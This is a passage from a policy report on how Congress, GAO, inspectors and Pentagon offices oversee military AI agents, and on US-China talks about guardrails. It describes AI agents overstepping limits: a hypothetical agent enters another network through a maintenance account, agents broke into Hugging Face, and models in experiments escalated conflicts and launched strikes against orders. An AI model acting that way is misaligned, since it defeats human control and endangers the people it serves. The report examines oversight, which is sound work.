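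Congress can refuse money more easily than it can attach conditions to it, because the Pentagon cannot spend what Congress has not provided. A stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December already bars the Pentagon from starting new programs. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that programs planned for fiscal 2027 generally cannot begin until Congress passes full-year funding. This is a strong restriction, but it applies regardless of safety. It can delay a new monitoring system along with the agents it would monitor, while agents the Pentagon already funds keep running.

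### What the new majorities plan

Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, is in line to chair it. The day after the election, he promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon, more public testimony from its senior officials, and a revived subcommittee on oversight and investigations. His topics, listed in House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), include the war against Iran, favoritism in contracts, strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, the use of troops in American cities, and political purges in the armed forces, but not AI.

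Smith says the list of priorities could be longer, and some items on it may still lead investigators to AI. An inquiry into the Iran war could examine how officers used Maven, and one into contracts could examine how the Pentagon chose its AI suppliers. But a subcommittee with those priorities will have a lot of other work to do before it looks at AI agents that exceed their permissions.

The Senate looks more promising for people who want such an inquiry. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, who is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's text on human judgment. Military Times reported that on 21 September he, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Coons may leave his post as the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee to lead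 the Foreign Relations Committee. The Republican chairs of the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation and the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats are also leaving Congress, which will lose some of their knowledge of these programs.

Democrats have not agreed on whether to create a special committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, write that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate party leader to Chuck Schumer. Schumer hasn't said where he stands.

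The incoming chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but a better argument for their position is that the armed services committees write the defense bill and already handle classified programs. A select panel could hire specialists and trace one incident from a company's laboratory to a military network, which no existing committee is well placed to do. But unless the House also gave the panel access to those programs and a say in the defense bill, it would have to persuade the armed services committee to act on its findings.

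The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November, has no jurisdiction and so stays out of the fight over it. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. It cannot issue subpoenas. It may learn of an incident at a company within days through an informal call from someone there, but a military officer who described a classified incident in such a call could be committing a crime.

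Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, are collecting lawmakers' promises to investigate. The promises cover AI companies, Nvidia, data centers, surveillance and much else, but military AI is not among the main subjects. Democrats and outside groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The armed services committees could learn a good deal from such an inquiry about the models the Pentagon buys, though not about how those models behave on its networks.

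### The October audit

GAO can examine an agency's records and interview its staff, and it does not answer to a party majority. Its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon, published on 14 October, is the most detailed public examination by an outside body. A provision in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill prompted the review.

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It includes six tenets from a 2021 memo, among them governance, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction," according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. So a project that ignores the tenets doesn't necessarily break a rule.

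GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answers from the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
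| Do any of the project's requirements align with the responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the component set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in its guidance? | 9 had |

Every tool that picks out targets has some risk in operational use, so an office that has found none may not have looked hard enough. The six projects with identified risks are therefore not necessarily the worrying ones. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, but Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage, and someone who hasn't yet designed the deployed version can honestly answer "don't know."

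GAO's survey of 10 projects can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If GAO had drawn the projects at random, finding a problem in three of them would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). GAO did not draw them at random, and it cautions that the results do not generalize, so even that range understates the uncertainty. The survey could also have missed rare problems. If 19 of the Pentagon's 378 reported projects had a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about 60% of the time.

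Pentagon officials compiled the figure of 378 from the data they had and told GAO that the real total was probably higher. Most federal agencies have to list their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate report on generative AI.

The survey answers were also 14 months old when GAO published them. GAO collected them between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's order to deploy new frontier models within 30 days, though it updated its project descriptions to March 2026. Officials described their own projects and nobody tested the systems for the survey, so a "yes" on monitoring doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an agent that left its network.

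Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes two individual complaints that are among the most useful findings. A Marine Corps respondent said responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, which are the hardest for an outside body to inspect. The Air Force said it could not get enough information about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

### A small office with a large job

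The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help the whole department follow these tenets, had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February. A council that brings together the Pentagon's AI offices did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the surveyed components said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

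GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. More discouragingly, officials had told GAO before publication that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while its parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, restructured.

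GAO cannot order the Pentagon to carry out its recommendations. Its earlier recommendations on identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and in September 2025 GAO recorded that the Pentagon had sent no further information about them. GAO has now asked Congress to consider using its power to order the Pentagon to carry them out.

The parent office has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks, who then held that post, said the arrangement should produce an "empowered" AI chief, according to a Congressional Research Service report on the office's later realignment. In August 2025 the Pentagon made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who holds that post, wants Congress to drop limits on military AI. By October the Pentagon had a "Super Intelligence Office"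 that supports Maven and aims for an "SI-First" military, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). It appears to be the same office under a new name. The people meant to urge caution therefore seem to work for the organization whose main task is to spread AI quickly.

Safety staff who work alongside developers can fix problems during design, and developers may listen to colleagues more readily than to auditors. But three people cannot work alongside the developers of 378 projects, and they would have difficulty stopping a project that their own superiors wanted.

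### The inspector general and the test office

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate complaints from inside the department and subpoena records, including classified ones. In a November 2024 report, the inspector general found that two documents meant to define the AI office's role were still drafts in June of that year, so other parts of the Pentagon did not clearly know what the AI office was responsible for. That confusion could make it unclear who is in charge in a crisis, and GAO found similar confusion two years later.

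The inspector general's independence has limits. By law, the defense secretary can block an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, although Congress must be told. A president can also dismiss an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed Robert Storch, whose office had written that report.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to having formal power to stop a weapon program. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. A major weapon program cannot go beyond limited production until the director has reported on its tests to the secretary of defense and Congress. The director can't veto the program, so the Pentagon can go ahead after a bad report, but Congress will already have the report.

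In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Divided among those 46 people, the AI projects the Pentagon has counted would come to eight each, and the staff also test ships, aircraft and missiles. The Senate's defense bill would give the office new duties on autonomous weapons and military AI, but these will mean little without the staff to carry them out. The production rule also suits missiles better than AI agents, because a supplier can copy an agent to a million computers without a production line.

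### The steering committee on advanced AI

The fiscal 2026 defense act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. Other members include the services' second-ranking officers, several under secretaries and the chief AI officer, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

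The committee's mandate comes closer to covering runaway AI than any other Pentagon body's. The committee must propose a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, and its strategy must include an assessment of whether people can override such systems "through technical, policy, or other operational controls." It must also study what adversaries are building and how to counter it.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and disband at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days.

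Even if the committee had started on time, it would have held only three or four required meetings before its report was due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members are among the busiest people in the department, so they may well leave the work to subordinates who cannot settle a dispute between two services. But several members can stop projects through their regular jobs. The vice chairman and the under secretary for research and engineering already help decide whether an autonomous weapon may proceed. If the committee persuaded them that no agent should connect to a weapon until it had passed a shutdown test, they could insist on that without a new law.

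### Commerce, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models for national security dangers, such as skill at hacking, under voluntary agreements. It shares methods with the Pentagon. Its specialists may understand a frontier model better than anyone else covered in this report except the company that made it, and they can sometimes examine the model before release. The center has no general authority to inspect a military network or order the Pentagon to shut down a system.

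On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence." Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding." An auditor could still help the Pentagon by finding that a company ignores its own alarms, as OpenAI did before the July attack. But the auditor would be examining the company, and nothing announced so far would let it inspect a model once it is on a classified system.

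Trump had floated an "AI Force" a week earlier, promising that the government would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it" as AI grows, while also "looking for BAD," according to *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," Gizmodo reported. Its powers over military systems, if any, are not publicly clear. As intelligence director, Clayton has access to secrets that a Commerce official would not see, and several of the agencies he coordinates are part of the Pentagon. But he does not command the armed forces, and his new force has the same conflict as the Pentagon's own AI office because it is meant both to promote AI and to watch it.

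### Comparing their powers

| Body | Can it see the system? | Can it understand it? | Can it compel answers? | Can it halt it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that runs the system | Yes, if its monitoring works | Varies | Yes, from its own staff | Yes |
| Armed services committees | Through briefings and reports | With help from a few specialists | Yes, but slowly if the Pentagon resists | No, though they can block later funding |
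| GAO | Through records and interviews | Yes, at the level of programs | It has a right to records, but cannot enforce its advice | No |
| Inspector general | Yes, unless the secretary blocks it | Partly | Yes | No |
| Responsible AI Division | Partly | Yes, but with three staff in February | No | No |
| Operational test office | Yes, for systems it tests | Yes, with half its former staff | Mostly, within those tests | It can delay full production, but not stop a system in use |
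| Steering committee | Through its members | It has no staff of its own | Through its members | Only through its members' other posts |
| Commerce Department's center | It sees companies' models, by agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Auditors under the accord | They see the companies | Not yet known | Only as far as the companies agree | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

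The president and the defense secretary could also order a halt to any of these systems. The table omits them because they are the people most of these bodies are supposed to oversee.

### An agent leaves its network

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an AI agent at a regional military command is compiling a daily report on which units are ready to fight. It is permitted to use only one classified network. Some figures are missing, so it uses a maintenance account to enter an intelligence agency's separate network, and it returns there every night.

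The people who defend the two networks would probably learn of it first. If they needed nine days, as OpenAI did in July, they would trace the activity to the agent on 10 March. They could close the maintenance account and stop the agent that afternoon. By then it would have made nine or ten visits.

After that, someone has to report the breach to superiors and outside bodies, and at each step somebody can decide that the matter is closed. The command would surely tell the intelligence agency, whose data the agent had read. It might also tell the Pentagon's AI office, whose council could discuss the case when it next met. Unless the Pentagon also told the supplier, the supplier could not warn its other customers, and its auditor and the Commerce Department's center would have nothing to examine. Clayton might hear of the breach as director of national intelligence, because it involved an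 intelligence network, whether or not the force he leads had any role.

Congress might not learn of the case for a long time. No current law specifically requires the Pentagon to report AI incidents to Congress, though general rules on network breaches might apply. Under the House's reporting program, the department would record the case internally. Senator Gillibrand's bill, if it covered this agent, would require the secretary to notify the armed services committees within seven days of discovery, by 17 March.

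An employee who thought the command was hiding something could also go to the inspector general. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets staff of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" about classified work this way. The inspector general then has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the secretary has seven more to pass it to the intelligence committees. A complaint made on 11 March could reach Congress by 1 April. It is open to argument whether the agent's visits would count as an urgent concern, and the employee would be risking their career by reporting them.

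Once the armed services committees knew about the incident, they could question officials behind closed doors within days. They might get the Pentagon to suspend similar agents simply by asking, because the department needs the committees' goodwill for its budget. If it refused, their surest tool would be the next defense act, which would probably pass in December, nine months later. If they asked GAO for a review and it took 25 months, as the last one did, the report would appear in spring 2029, when the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times.

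### Too slow, or early enough to matter

In a January speech, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. Oversight that arrives after nine months or two years is too late to stop an agent, and it takes up the time of people who could be building a better one.

The complaint about expertise is also partly fair. Few members of Congress could read an agent's log, and many of the officials who brief them couldn't either. Financial auditing is a much older practice than counting an agent's unsanctioned actions, yet Boudreaux notes that the Pentagon is still the only federal department that has never passed a full financial audit.

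Legislators can ask many of the right questions without technical knowledge, such as who is allowed to shut an agent down, when somebody last practiced doing so and how long it took. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation, made a nontechnical criticism at a 2025 hearing, saying that the Pentagon has enough senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what."

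The better reply to Hegseth is that much of oversight's effect comes before an incident. A program office that expects operational testers to try an enemy's tricks has a reason to try them first. An official who must explain a waiver to Congress in an unclassified letter may decide not to ask for one. GAO's audit gives a small hint of this effect. The responsible-AI council had stopped meeting by the end of 2024 and started again in August 2025, while GAO was asking questions about it. The timing may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the audit had an effect more than a year before GAO published its findings. The audit achieved less on staffing, where the remedy cost money and the posts stayed empty.

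The strength of the effect depends on whether officials expect anyone to find out. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor that prevents serious incidents with an agent costs $1 million a year. Without it, there is a 5% chance of an incident each year, and Congress would cut $50 million from the program if it learned of one. If Congress always learned, the expected loss would be $2.5 million a year, and a manager who considered only the budget would buy the monitor. If Congress learned of one incident in five, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the same manager would skip it. A reporting law that brought four incidents in five to Congress would raise the expected loss to $2 million, so the manager would buy the monitor even if nobody on the committee ever examined the agent.

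## The argument that restraint would help China

The Trump administration's main objection to testing, approval and reporting is that they take time, which China would use to get ahead. The argument assumes that whoever fields AI first gains a military advantage, perhaps a decisive one, and that China will not wait while the United States writes rules. On those assumptions, slower adoption would raise the risk of losing a war more than it would lower the risk of losing control of an AI system.

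People can accept this argument and still take runaway AI seriously. A general might expect an AI agent to damage a Pentagon network one day and still prefer that to fighting an enemy whose software finds targets twice as fast as US software.

### The officials who make it

Air Force Secretary Meink made this argument in September when he said the country must not lose the AI race, and so did the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley when he warned against "unilateral disarmament." Stanley granted that any technology carries risks, MeriTalk reported. He spoke hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. His warning is an argument against slowing down alone, so it is no longer persuasive if China would slow down too.

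President Trump goes further and plays down the danger itself. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), on 13 September he attributed warnings about AI to unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen," and added that "whoever wins AI wins." He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has similarly called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

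Defense Secretary Hegseth acted on this argument in a memorandum of 9 January that directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Three days later he launched a strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to deliver results within months. In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) object that the memorandum gives no real guidance on obeying the laws of war or leaving time for Congress to oversee the work. Both are longtime critics of the arms industry, but Hegseth himself has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

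### How far ahead the United States is

Stanley said, without giving a figure, that the American technology sector "is ahead" and will stay ahead. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Both officials were defending their administration's policies, and neither was assessing military AI. A country can lead in chips, in models or in what its troops use.

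Plumb and Horowitz, two former Pentagon officials, argue in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that adoption by the armed forces will decide the AI race with China. They warn that Chinese adoption is speeding up while the Pentagon has not moved beyond pilot projects, but they don't measure the gap between the two countries.

How much a guardrail would help China depends on how far ahead American laboratories are. Suppose the Pentagon tests every new model for 100 days and China fields its own models immediately. If American laboratories are three years ahead, the delay hardly matters. If they are two months ahead, Chinese forces would field a model of the same quality about 40 days before American forces did. As long as testers could work on several models at once, the Pentagon would stay 100 days behind the laboratories rather than fall further behind with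 each new model.

An administration confident of a lead of many years should therefore worry less about a test that takes a few months. The worry could still be justified if the lead might disappear quickly, for example through theft. Talking to China might help settle the question. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

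### Whether guardrails slow the armed forces down

Some guardrails clearly slow deployment. A 100-day test cannot fit into the 30 days that Hegseth allows for deploying a new frontier model. But officers have to trust a tool before they will use it. Software that proposes a target in one minute saves no time if an officer then spends an hour redoing the work by hand.

Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy." They cite a program that combines data from across the armed forces so that commanders can act on it faster. Operators worked directly with engineers, and the program had a basic working version in 18 months and reached commands around the world six months later. Plumb used to head the office that led this work, so she is defending her own record. The example shows that a program can move quickly under the Pentagon's existing rules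 on human oversight, but one success can't show that guardrails made it faster. Both authors want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster than it does, so it is hard to dismiss them as opponents of military AI.

### Whether an unreliable system is an advantage

Fielding a weapon first helps only if it works. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that American commanders in Vietnam expected electronic sensors to transform the battlefield, but the Vietcong defeated the sensors with fairly simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, congressional auditors examined the claim that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, and found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. The United States still won that war easily, so the example shows that contractors oversold the bombs, not that the bombs were useless.

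AI can also fail in ways that a bomb cannot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews two experiments in which language models made decisions for imaginary governments or armed forces. In the first, from 2024, all five models escalated conflicts early, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In the second, from 2025, some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. These models are now old, and no armed force is known to have given a language model control of its missiles. Still, a faster system does not help a commander if it starts a war he was trying to avoid.

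Reliability matters more for some jobs than others. A missile defense that stops eight missiles in ten is far better than none, so a navy might sensibly field it early. A targeting program that is right about eight targets in ten could destroy many enemy launchers but also kill a great many civilians.

### Whether China has the same problem

Chinese engineers train models by broadly similar methods, so there is no obvious reason why their agents should be easier to control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. He warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence,"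 the Trump administration's name for AI.)

Some people in China share this concern. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, said in November that managing the risks of military AI had become urgent. He was commenting on a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands supported international rules for military AI, as reported in Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A statement like that is easy for a government to make, and it doesn't show how the Chinese military runs its own systems.

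If China does have the same problem, a Chinese force that skips its tests may get less from its speed than Americans fear. But the United States still would not be safe, because a Chinese drone that fired on an American ship by mistake could start a war that neither government wanted.

### A two-country game

A simple game shows how these premises fit together. The United States and China each choose either to race, by fielding military AI without waiting for guardrails, or to hold back. A country that races loses 1 point to expense and ordinary accidents. If it races alone, it also gains an advantage worth 4 points, and its rival loses 4. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each scores −1. If both hold back, each scores 0.

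With these payoffs, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores −1 by racing and −4 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and each scores −1, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back.

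If a loss of control would harm both countries, whoever caused it, then each country that races adds an expected harm *H* to both. *H* is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the points each country would lose, so a 5% chance of losing 40 points gives an *H* of 2. The table shows the American score, and China's is the mirror image.

| | No shared harm (*H* = 0) | *H* = 2 | *H* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
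| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the US races | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Only China races | −4 | −6 | −9 |
| Both race | −1 | −5 | −11 |
| Best choice for the US | Race | Race | Hold back |

A shared danger doesn't necessarily stop the race. When *H* is 2, each country still does best by racing, and both end up much worse off than before. A country that holds back avoids only the risk it would have created and is still exposed to its rival's. Holding back becomes the better choice when *H* is above 3, which is the advantage of 4 minus the cost of 1. This is true even if the other country races. When *H* is 5, for example, a country facing a racing rival scores −9 if it holds back and −11 if it races.

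In these terms, the administration's argument is that *H* is below 3. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *H*, and each government acts on its own estimate. If Washington believed *H* was 5 and Beijing believed it was 2, the United States would hold back while China raced, which is the outcome American officials fear.

Inspections can make restraint the better choice even when *H* is low. Suppose both countries have promised to hold back, and a country that catches the other cheating starts racing in time to cancel the advantage. Let *v* be the chance that it catches a cheater. When *H* is 2, a cheater scores 1 if it isn't caught and −5 if it is, so its average score is (1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × (−5), or 1 − 6*v*. Keeping the promise scores 0, so it is better than cheating if inspectors catch more than one violation in six. With no shared harm, the cheater's average is 3 − 4*v*, and inspectors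 would have to catch more than three in four. Inspections can therefore be less thorough when both sides have more to lose from runaway AI.

The game's numbers are invented, and it exaggerates the disadvantage of restraint by assuming that a country that holds back loses the whole advantage. A rule that agents must keep logs they cannot edit might cause almost no delay, and the United States could adopt it alone without giving China an advantage.

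### Slowing development or guarding its use

The two best-known proposals for restraint this fall were about development. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures have time to catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Népszava. Senator Sanders introduced his pause bill eleven days later. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also called for a pause and said it "can't wait until 2027."

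The strongest objection to these proposals is that restraint would help China. Amodei's call is voluntary, and neither he nor Congress can bind a Chinese laboratory. Sanders has tried to address this by urging Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause and a ban on superintelligence. Until they do, an American pause would apply only to companies subject to American law.

A pause would also do little about the systems the Pentagon already has. Agents on GenAI.mil would keep running, and Maven would keep helping officers choose targets. By contrast, most of the guardrails in the defense bills let companies build better models as fast as they can but require testing, a human decision or a working off switch before the armed forces rely on one.

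Opposing a pause is therefore consistent with supporting guardrails on use. The race argument still applies to some guardrails, though. If Chinese drones fire without waiting for human approval, American drones that have to wait for it could lose. An agreement with China would be most useful for rules like this approval requirement, because a country that follows them alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

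### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain with people, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. The first dialogue took place in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

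Trump wanted little more than talks with China on AI. Before he met Xi in Washington in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. But by 29 September Trump was saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

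Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A government can also share only what it knows. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Washington could not have identified the source until OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began. By then China might have concluded that the American military was responsible.

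Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump, who had resisted guardrails two months earlier, announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

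The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control," as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not mention limits on military systems.

Even as Bessent described it, the understanding requires very little. An officer who launches 300 drones and lets them choose their own targets is "involved" in the operation. A software agent that breaks into a foreign network might not count as a major operation. The Pentagon already says that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, so it would probably not have to change anything. The talks are therefore some evidence that China will discuss limits, but little evidence that it would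 accept one that required it to give something up.

Bessent's aims for the dialogue include sharing ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. This could make both countries' systems safer without inspections, although each side might hesitate to show the other how it finds weaknesses. The two governments had set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. It is not publicly clear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

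### Why software is harder to check than missiles

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding. Compliance with nuclear treaties was easier to monitor because inspectors could measure physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

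No comparable instrument exists for an AI guardrail. An inspector could count 500 drones in a hangar but could not tell from the outside whether their software waits for a person's approval before firing. Even if the owner demonstrated the approval step, engineers could remove it an hour after the inspector left and copy the new version to every drone. Reading the software might not be enough either, because researchers still can't reliably predict what a model will do by looking inside it. Neither country is likely to show the other its military software anyway, since an enemy could use it to find weaknesses.

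Fujimoto and Benz list three further differences from nuclear weapons, which they take from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies rather than governments lead AI development. The technology is digital and doesn't need the large industrial plants that bombs do. It also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it. The second difference is smaller for frontier models, which companies train in enormous data centers that satellites can see. A pause in training might therefore be easier to verify than a rule about how soldiers use a finished model, though governments would find the pause much harder to accept.

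For these reasons, Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits. They want AI researchers to work with arms control specialists on better verification methods. Meanwhile, governments could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than formal limits. The incident channel is one such measure, if the two countries use it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

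Another proposal relies on deterrence instead of inspection. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2025, any country that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one. But while a missile launch is hard to mistake, a data center used in a bid for dominance may look much like an ordinary one from outside. A government that guessed wrong could attack a harmless project and start a conflict.
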